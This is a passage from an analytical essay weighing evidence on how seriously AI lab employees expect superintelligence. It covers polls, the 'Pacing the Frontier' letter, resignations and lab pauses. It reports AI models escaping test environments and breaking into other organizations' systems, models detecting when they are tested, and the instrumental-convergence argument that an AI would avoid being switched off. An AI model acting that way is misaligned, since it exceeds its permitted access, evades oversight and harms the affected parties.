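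Sacher and colleagues think experience explains most of the disagreement. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff have watched AI do more, but they don't seem to hold a different theory of the economy.

### A company that teaches its staff what to expect

The 91% may reflect Amodei's influence as well as the staff's experience. He speaks to the whole company twice a month, in talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", and posts long memos on Slack. According to a Washington Post investigation excerpted on Slashdot, he established "a constellation of beliefs" among the staff. Staff also share ideas and worries in personal notebooks on Slack.

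In his essays, the chief executive describes AI in terms of Nobel laureates and says it could arrive within a year or two. An employee who had absorbed that forecast without further thought would answer the Nobel question with a confident yes, and so would one who had thought about little else for ten years. If many respondents got their view from the same essays, their 1,334 answers are much weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions.

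The answers about people's own jobs are better evidence. A payroll clerk who is asked how much of her job a machine will be able to do has to think about her own week, because she can't take the answer from an essay. This may be why these answers are less extreme than the ones about Nobel Prizes.

These people were also selected, both by Anthropic's hiring and by their own choice to work there. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. A poll of Anthropic's staff in its first year would therefore have been close to a poll of safety researchers.

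Candidates at Anthropic still sit a "culture interview" as well as technical tests. 机器之心's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026), a Chinese article that cites TIME, includes a sample question: if Anthropic decided not to release a model because it couldn't be sure the model was safe, would you accept your shares becoming worthless? This is better than most questions because it asks about a sacrifice, but candidates can say yes without giving anything up, and anyone clever enough to reach the interview can guess which answer the interviewer wants. The question will keep out people who find the subject ridiculous and can't hide it, but I doubt it keeps out many others.

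Amodei doesn't appear to think the filter is perfect either. In August 2026 he was reportedly worried that new hires weren't there for the company's mission (Landymore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*). Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. 机器之心 also relays a blogger's account of a call with an early investor, who said that some newer staff don't share the founders' values and that some older staff have changed their minds. That is second-hand gossip from an anonymous source, and I'd give it almost no weight if the better sources didn't suggest the same thing.

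Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in late 2025 and more than 5,000 a year later, so at least two in five had been there for a year or less. If those people were much more skeptical than the founders, we might expect the Nobel figure to be lower than 91%. Perhaps the newer employees answered the poll less often, or perhaps few people stay skeptical for long in a workplace where AI agents work six times as many hours as people.

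### One employee's view of OpenAI

OpenAI's staff work with similar tools, but an employee there gives a very different picture. The employee, who said that OpenAI had roughly doubled every year, is probably the researcher Leo Gao, since another participant in the thread thanked him by username for his comments. He guessed how opinion among his colleagues divides. One reader took this to mean that most people at the labs don't take their leaders seriously about extinction or about superintelligence being within reach.

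That reader found it insane that people who talk every day, work on the same projects and look at the same evidence could reach such different conclusions and not bother to resolve their differences. They wondered whether the labs had a taboo against discussing the disagreement.

The employee answered that no taboo was necessary. People care about their pay, whether they enjoy the work, whether their colleagues are pleasant, and their families and houses. Few people expect the average Amazon employee to have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, or the average Waymo employee to have them about self-driving cars. People avoid projects they think are doomed and like ones that seem exciting, but most don't think much further about what the work will lead to. Leaders struggle to make staff believe anything in particular, and a company that hired only people who agreed with it would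 find hiring much harder.

Another participant objected that delivery drones won't kill the people who work on them, while extinction or a dictatorship would affect every employee's own life. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it is about what people should think about, and many people don't think about things they know they should, such as their pensions.

The account from OpenAI and the poll from Anthropic conflict less than they seem to. A person with no strong belief about where AI is going can still answer a poll question about 2030. The reader's summary also combined two separate opinions, since an engineer could dismiss talk of extinction and still expect superintelligence before her children finish school. In September Axios wrote that many people who build AI, or use it obsessively, worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. That can also be true, because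 in a company of 5,000, "many" could be 500 people, and the other 4,500 might never mention the subject.

Still, one employee's guess about what thousands of colleagues think is the kind of second-order belief in dispute here. He knows far more about them than an outsider does, but he mostly sees the people who work near him and few of those in sales. His friends at work probably resemble him, as friends tend to.

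### Who joins and who leaves

The same employee described how OpenAI came to be this way. He said that many people who are convinced of existential risk refuse to join. Those who join and care a great deal often leave, largely because they become very stressed. Most of the others who leave feel sidelined or unhappy. He could think of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such beliefs, in circumstances he called pretty complicated, and he thought others had done as much and kept their jobs.

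One participant drew a harsher conclusion. OpenAI didn't start out short of people with strong opinions about safety, so if such people now stay away and the ones inside feel sidelined, this participant thinks the company has actively filtered them out. The employee put more weight on growth and on the habits new hires bring.

Hiring may lower the share of staff who are seriously worried about extinction more than departures do, though departures attract more attention. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 people, 400 are seriously worried. Over a year, 20% of the worried people and 5% of the others leave. That leaves 320 worried people and 570 others, so the worried share falls from 40% to about 36%. The lab then grows to 2,000 by hiring 1,110 people, of whom 10% are worried. It now has 431 worried employees, or about 22% of staff.

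If the same number of people had left, but worried staff had been as likely to leave as everyone else, the share would still have fallen to about 23%. The new hires account for nearly all of the drop, and the departures that made the news account for less than two percentage points.

In this example, the number of worried employees also rose from 400 to 431. A safety researcher with friends at the lab might know more worried people there than before and conclude that the lab was becoming more serious, even though the worried share of its staff had almost halved. The change would be even faster among employees the researcher never meets.

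These filters sort people by how afraid they are, not by whether they expect superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming and will probably go well has no reason to refuse a job at OpenAI and no special reason to find it stressful. If anything, they have more reason than most to apply. A lab could therefore lose nearly all of its frightened employees and keep all of those who expect superintelligence to go well. The account from OpenAI is good evidence that safety researchers could overestimate how much lab staff fear superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they overestimate how many expect it.

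People who leave one lab, or refuse to join it, often work at another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and presumably many people who turned OpenAI down joined Anthropic. These choices lower the share of worried people at one company and raise it at the other, so Anthropic's 91% is a poor guide to the rest of the industry. We would learn more from a similar poll at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta than from another thousand answers from Anthropic.

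People worried about AI risk may be turning away from Anthropic. Several prominent people in AI safety broke with the company before its share offering in November 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. If worried people start refusing jobs there, as they have at OpenAI, the company will have to grow by hiring people who are less worried. We might not notice for years, because the early staff who give the company its reputation would still be there to give interviews.

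### What researchers say off the record

Lab staff can tell a journalist who promises not to publish their names things they wouldn't say in an employer's poll. Jasmine Sun talked to each of her interviewees at the labs for about an hour about AI in general and how hopeful they were. Most had no advice for an ordinary 17-year-old. She told Qureshi in June 2026 that some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers, and that their politics and beliefs about AI varied.

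Lab staff who expected mass job losses had different reasons for continuing to build AI. Some were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Some thought it was coming whatever they did. Others wanted to avoid ending up in what people in San Francisco call the "permanent underclass", the people who will have nothing left to sell once machines can do their work.

That last motive is easy to mistake for ordinary greed, but an engineer who takes the best-paid job available because wages may soon be worthless is acting on a belief about AI. Safety researchers usually judge seriousness by whether someone gives up money, so they could miss people who believe just as firmly and have decided to earn as much as they can while money still matters. However, this motive requires only a belief in AGI, not in superintelligence.

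Other people Sun met were thinking about what comes after AGI. At a conference workshop, one man told her that everybody there was worried about what would happen to humans, but he was more worried that humans would stay in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" He thought superintelligent AIs would be more deserving than people and more important to preserve. Another influential man said on a walk that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

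Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the labs, and she described both men only as influential people in the AI world, so they may not work at a lab. But both clearly take superintelligence seriously, and they might still look like skeptics in a survey that measured belief by asking whether superintelligence worried them.

Fear has also become embarrassing in some of these circles. Sun says "doomer" is now Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, for someone who would have voted against the Industrial Revolution and stayed on the farm. She thinks this stigma discourages impressionable young people from working on safety, though technical safety research has suffered less, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken up.

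If she is right, an ambitious researcher gains status by saying that AGI will arrive in 2028 and may lose status by adding that it could kill us. Status is then another reason, besides salary, to give more weight to a warning than to a predicted date, and to read less into a colleague's silence about danger. At Anthropic, where a job interview can include a question about giving up shares for safety, the incentives may be reversed.

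Sun interviewed friends who were researchers, not a random sample of any lab's staff, and people who agree to spend an hour discussing the future of AI with a journalist have usually thought about it before. But their employers weren't present, so it is hard to explain what they told her as a sales pitch.

### How people outside the labs compare

Surveys outside the labs suggest that the people who expect the most from AI are not the most afraid of it. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, discussed Pew's polls of American adults and AI experts with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The public was increasingly apprehensive, partly because many people thought AI was fundamentally uncontrollable. The experts were far more optimistic.

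The typical American therefore expects much less of AI than Anthropic's staff do, and fears it more than the typical expert does. The public may well take AI more seriously than experts if seriousness means fear, but takes it far less seriously than Anthropic's staff if it means expecting a great deal soon. So a safety researcher can infer rather little about what an engineer expects from the engineer's cheerfulness.

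People can also be optimistic about AI because they haven't encountered the arguments that it is dangerous. Of the 111 AI experts who answered the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. For example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems would have reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, because both would let it prove more theorems. This is one of the main reasons safety researchers think a superintelligence could be dangerous without any malice. An expert who hasn't heard of it might expect superintelligence within ten years and see no problem.

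Lab researchers are probably more likely to have heard the phrase than those experts were, because they work with so many safety researchers. I'm less sure about other lab staff. A recruiter at Anthropic might know the phrase from one of Amodei's talks without ever having wondered whether the idea was true, while a recruiter at Meta who knew it would probably have sought it out.

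## What lab staff have signed, and why some have resigned

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing was a more public step than answering a survey, and most did so under their own names. Six weeks later one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 100 million views.

### A request for tools

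The signers ask only that the US government support work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country dares to slow down alone.

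In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk from AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the 2026 statement, according to The Decoder. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed it. So did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Neither Altman nor Hassabis appeared by name on the first day.

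The statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the breach alarmed people inside and outside the labs. Some signers may therefore have been thinking about the breach rather than about what a superintelligence might do.

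The list grew quickly and then almost stopped growing. It had 1,224 names a day after publication, 1,273 on 30 July according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August according to Willison (2026). In September the press was still reporting "more than 1,300". About 86% of the people who had signed by 2 August had done so by the first evening, presumably because the organizers had approached them before publication. Fewer than 200 more signed in the next five days, despite heavy press coverage.

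### What share of each company signed

akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, counts 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked elsewhere, for example at Microsoft, Amazon or Thinking Machines. Turning these numbers into shares is surprisingly hard, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many people work there.

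Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, took headcounts from LinkedIn on the day of publication. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, but that probably includes contractors and former staff who never updated their profiles. Palazzolo put OpenAI's staff at roughly 4,500 in a chart of the company's leadership that The Information updated on 16 July. That figure may be out of date and too low, since OpenAI already had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach 8,000 by December, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. If hiring had gone to plan, OpenAI would have had about 6,000 by late July.

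| Company | First-day signers | Headcount used | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (Palazzolo) | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 6,000 (if hiring went to plan) | 5.5% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, apparently DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Google | 191 | 180,000 (round figure for the whole company) | 0.1% |
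| Meta | 62 | 70,000 (round figure for the whole company) | 0.1% |

The last two rows are weak evidence about AI researchers, because most people at Google and Meta work on things like advertising, phones and maps. The 1.9% figure for DeepMind includes signers who work elsewhere in Google, such as a security chief at Google Cloud, so DeepMind's own share must be lower if LinkedIn's headcount is right.

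By any of these figures, Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign. The size of the gap is unclear, because their share was three times OpenAI's by LinkedIn's count but only 1.3 times by Palazzolo's. A safety researcher who sees Anthropic's staff as believers and OpenAI's as careerists could cite the first ratio as support, but the second counts somewhat against that view.

Averages also don't show who signed. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, and thinks the organizers concentrated on them. This pattern fits the claim by Samuel Marks of Anthropic that concern rises with seniority, but it would also appear if the organizers wrote to famous people first. The less prominent signatories include recruiters, sales staff, a content producer and a network engineer whose job sounds much like Dana's.

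### What the signers wrote

Seventy of the first-day signers left a public comment, but only two used the word "superintelligence" or "superintelligent". Both worked at Meta, perhaps the big lab least known for believing in it. One of them, who leads a safety evaluation platform there, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared controlling it to playing chess against an opponent you cannot beat.

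Several others described superintelligence without using the word. Zhao wrote that labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He is probably also the source of the unflattering account of his colleagues' interest in the subject. An anonymous Anthropic employee said that outsiders still suspect the capabilities are marketing, while people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond our control in two years or four.

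That last comment is another guess about what colleagues think, and it is hard to reconcile with Gao's account of OpenAI unless the two companies differ greatly. More likely, people who argue about whether it will be two years or four mostly talk to each other.

About a dozen comments concern AI that does AI research. Nicholas Joseph is clearly a capabilities researcher: he leads Anthropic's pretraining, the stage that produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and had significantly sped up progress, and that he wasn't sure "if or where it tops out". He argued for being able to slow down, but did not predict anything far above the human level.

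Others gave reasons that require no belief in superintelligence at all:

- A Google researcher argued that if AI is going to be as transformative as electricity, we should introduce it deliberately.
- An Anthropic employee listed risks to jobs, democracy and the environment, and wanted binding regulation.
- An anonymous signer at Meta thought people had exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models, but worried that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals.

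Signers also disagreed about pacing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wasn't sure that automated AI research was the right thing to pace. A senior researcher at Google thought attempts at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

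The 70 people who commented make up 6% of the first-day list, and they probably feel more strongly than those who only signed. If even they mostly wrote about speed, competition and control, we shouldn't assume that the other 1,064 had superintelligence in mind.

Some lab staff expect superintelligence and look forward to it. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed while opposing any stop and hoping for a future with a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences", according to a statement Mowshowitz reprints.

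### The forecast of fifty

Ten months earlier, in September 2025, two people who knew the labs well discussed how many lab employees would speak out. That month, *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, 2025) argued that people who join labs to reduce existential risk and would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race should say so publicly. Gao, one of those who replied, repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seems really bad, and said he wished we could coordinate not to do it.

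Later in the discussion, a critic of the labs said it would make a huge difference if many lab researchers said, in effect, "please shut everyone down including me". Another participant doubted that a handful of safety researchers saying this would matter, and said he would be "pretty shocked" if you could get more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees to say it.

The forecaster was almost certainly Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another participant calls him Neel, and he mentions working at DeepMind and recently appearing on the 80,000 Hours podcast, both of which fit Nanda. The critic was probably Nate Soares. Others in the thread call him Nate, and the forecaster thanks him for writing a book on the subject.

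Nanda was forecasting how many people would ask for a global stop, but the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that might make a slowdown possible one day. The forecast and the number of signers differ by a factor of more than twenty, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Perhaps half a dozen of the 70 comments say plainly that AI development should slow down soon.

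Nanda had drawn this distinction himself. He called even Gao's statement "obviously reasonable" because someone who opposed any government ban could agree with it. He was puzzled that people treated it as the commitment the post had demanded. By that standard, the 2026 statement was easy to sign. Nanda signed it and said that making sure the option exists is obviously good.

Soares, if it was him, also accepted that getting above 50 might be hard at the time. So the inside and critical views agreed, but nobody has tested either by asking lab staff to sign a call for a global stop. A test today wouldn't settle what would have happened in 2025, because lab staff have since seen their models break into other companies.

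The statement surprised some people who had thought hard about the labs. Mowshowitz called it strong evidence that support for avoiding catastrophe was greater than he and others had believed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about humanity's choices, largely because of the statement. Both seem to have underestimated lab staff, which is some of the best direct evidence for any version of the underestimation claim. But they underestimated the staff's willingness to support coordination in public, and someone can be willing to do that without expecting superintelligence.

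### What a signature cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Anthropic noted that its own research on recursive self-improvement, from the month before, supported the same view. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, the chief science officer and the company's official position. Signing therefore took no courage, and an ambitious engineer might have worried more about not signing.

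Yet 267 of the first-day signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. More than a third of Google's signers did so, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and less than a fifth of OpenAI's. Google had not joined the public endorsements, so its staff may have felt less safe being named. But Meta hadn't either, and its signers were about as willing to be named as OpenAI's. At least some people believed that putting their names to even this mild request could harm them.

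Other letters help show what staff will sign in different circumstances. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI while the Pentagon was negotiating with their own employers. That letter put pressure on their bosses, whereas *Pacing the Frontier*, which 521 employees of the same two companies signed on its first day, put pressure on Washington. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return as chief executive. Nearly everybody at a lab will sign something if their jobs and shares seem to depend on it and all their colleagues are signing.

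Roughly 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but that doesn't show that they don't care, because very different amounts of belief could produce the same list. In a hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, if 10% expect superintelligence, and 80% of those believers and 2% of everyone else sign, there are 490 signatures. If 40% expect it, but only 20% of the believers and 3% of the rest sign, there are also 490. The list doesn't show how readily believers sign, which you would have to know to tell these cases apart.

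Some believers have explained why they keep quiet. Nanda argued in 2025 that public statements by safety researchers would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the lab, and that senior figures might come to see safety staff as "radical troublemakers". He preferred to persuade decision-makers privately. A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, probably Richard Ngo, described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI. He felt this even when he was roughly indifferent about leaving.

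Other believers disagree with the remedy. In the same thread, someone who works on capabilities at OpenAI said dangerous superintelligence was probably the number one threat to humanity, but called the odds of it killing or disempowering us in the next few decades "tiny". This person opposed a pause, partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Someone with these views could easily decline to sign a statement about pacing and still take superintelligence seriously in the first sense and, in a distant way, the fifth.

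A signature is just as ambiguous. Soares, whose criticism Mowshowitz reprints, suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" was serving two meanings. Ordinary readers would think of models breaking out of test environments and hacking companies, while signers could privately mean machines that replicate, build their own factories and crush humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous on purpose and thought this was the right choice, because bolder wording would have lost signatures. The vagueness helped the organizers, who were trying to influence Washington, but it makes the list much less useful as evidence of what lab staff believe than a shorter list under a blunter sentence would have been.

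### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon had signed in July as an Anthropic employee. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, which is capabilities work. His alarm is therefore better evidence about the wider staff than the alarm of someone a lab hired to work on AI's risks.

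His stated reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that their safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

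Coxon also said he expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Amodei has explicitly rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. On this point Coxon sounds like the Anthropic employees who told RobertM that they were more convinced of superintelligence than their chief executive. He takes superintelligence seriously in all five senses, including the fourth, since he gave up his job.

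Leaving also cost him money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. At the time, Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could have valued it at nearly $2 trillion. He still held equity in OpenAI, but urging its researchers to reconsider their work was unlikely to make that equity more valuable.

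In the same interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead, but he worried about what the pressure would do later. He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pushing on. He was also disturbed that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. These observations are fairly moderate, unlike his post, and they make it harder to dismiss him as someone who had lost perspective.

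In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that the researcher wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, safety researchers would be wrong to assume either that OpenAI's staff have thought this through or that Anthropic's staff haven't.

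Few people can make that comparison from experience, and his matches Gao's account of OpenAI. But he knew OpenAI for well over two years and Anthropic for only four months, and someone who leaves a company for its rival is likely to have had a low opinion of the company they left. He also presumably knew the researchers around him much better than the people in sales.

### Earlier departures

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*, compares Coxon with the people who left before him. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and said he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril".

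Not all of these statements are evidence of belief in superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint an engineer could also make about a car company. He has certainly thought about superintelligence for years, and his 2019 forecast of AGI is one sign that he took it seriously early, but his resignation alone doesn't show this. Sharma's sentence is too vague to show what he believes about superintelligence.

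The size of Coxon's audience also doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree with him. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million, though both men were more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against data centers in the meantime and was ready to hear bad news about AI, and that people then repeated the warning because everybody else was. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe.

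### What the people who stayed said

Outsiders learned more about Anthropic from the replies of Coxon's colleagues than from his resignation. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon with his own estimate of the danger, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Marks agreed in a separate thread, and said researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

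All three still worked there. They agreed with Coxon about the danger but disagreed about what to do, so a resignation is mainly evidence of whether someone thinks staying helps. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Someone who shares that fear can believe everything Coxon believes and still keep working at the lab.

Newport, a firm skeptic, guesses in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that AI companies build risky autonomous agents because their leaders and many of their employees hold a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He finds this outrageous, but he doesn't think they are pretending.

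But Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues who train or sell models think. No comparable group of OpenAI employees replied to say whether Coxon had misjudged them.

The 2025 discussion offers a better clue to why a believer working on capabilities might stay. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. They stayed because they thought it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, though they counted the acceleration of AI as a downside. They added that they would probably quit if they thought large fractions of people at other labs felt the same way.

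So the employee's decision to stay depends on what they think people at other labs believe. If they underestimate how many people at OpenAI or Google share their fears, they may stay when they would otherwise leave, and someone at OpenAI may be staying for the same mistaken reason. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. A Google engineer wrote, more hopefully, that coordination becomes possible once people in every lab, and in both China and America, can see that the others want to slow down too.

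## What the companies' conduct shows about belief

While lab staff were signing statements and resigning, their employers were making decisions with far more at stake than signing a statement. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training in certain circumstances, warned that AI might soon build its own successors, halted some training after its models got into other organizations' computers, and sold shares to the public. Decisions like these can seem like better evidence of belief than anything a company's leaders say.

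A company's decision is evidence that it believes superintelligence is coming only if a company without that belief would have decided differently. A lab that expects superintelligence in 2029 and a lab that expects only a very good office assistant would both buy chips, hire researchers and look for customers.

### A warning and a conditional pause

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI is already speeding up AI research and that full recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A month earlier, according to Axios, Clark gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

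Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026.

The gains in judgment were smaller. Favaro and Clark describe 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and the company asked its models what to do next. Another model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark put that last figure in a footnote, but an advertisement would probably have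 omitted it.

Favaro and Clark think progress is unlikely to stall. They expect AI to do most AI development while people choose the direction, and they think AI may plausibly choose the direction later too. Even then, they expect most people's lives to change only as fast as drug trials and elections allow, which is close to Dario Amodei's view. So their paper is good evidence that people at the top of Anthropic expect self-improving AI, but much weaker evidence that they expect the almost magical results RobertM has in mind.

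ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that the company had only said it would be good to have the option of a global pause, although some headlines said it had urged one. Favaro and Clark write that they expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

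A promise with so many conditions requires no sacrifice today, so a company that privately did not believe in superintelligence could have made it. But someone who sincerely feared superintelligence, and thought that stopping alone would let a more careless lab take the lead, would have attached the same conditions.

The paper's timing made some observers suspicious. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering the week before, and had recently passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI lab, at $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found in the paper "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" (*RSI Is the New AGI*).

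Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a stricter test. If the lab with the best model wants a slowdown, it should let everyone else use that model but bar its own staff from using it for frontier research. The frontier would then stop advancing, and no lab would pull ahead. Anthropic does the opposite. Howard opposes a slowdown, so he was criticizing Anthropic's inconsistency, not its pace. But his rule works only if the next lab to take the lead also accepts it, so Anthropic could object to it for the same reason it objects to pausing alone.

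### What the companies stopped, and for how long

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI then paused some work.

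Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, which covered the company's higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and an environment is one such task with its tools and scoring. The company mentions no pause in pretraining, which is usually the larger stage. OpenAI's pause was also in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

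| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing stopped, but the company threw away part of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to the environments it used for training | About a month |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
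| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Its own cybersecurity tests of those models | "Briefly" |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models | Several weeks, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |

The sums were small for companies of this size. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. OpenAI's new safeguards are more expensive. The company said they would add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

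Lost time may matter more than either figure. In a LessWrong discussion about safety work at the labs, one commenter argued that capabilities researchers hate delayed releases but barely mind losing 5% of their computing power to a safety team. If so, two weeks without some reinforcement learning was a real sacrifice, though a short one. Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. Gizmodo concluded that the labs were paying lip service to a slowdown while continuing to train and release models.

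The summer pauses are poor evidence of belief in superintelligence, because they were a response to models that already existed. Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. Any software company that had broken into strangers' computers might do the same, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

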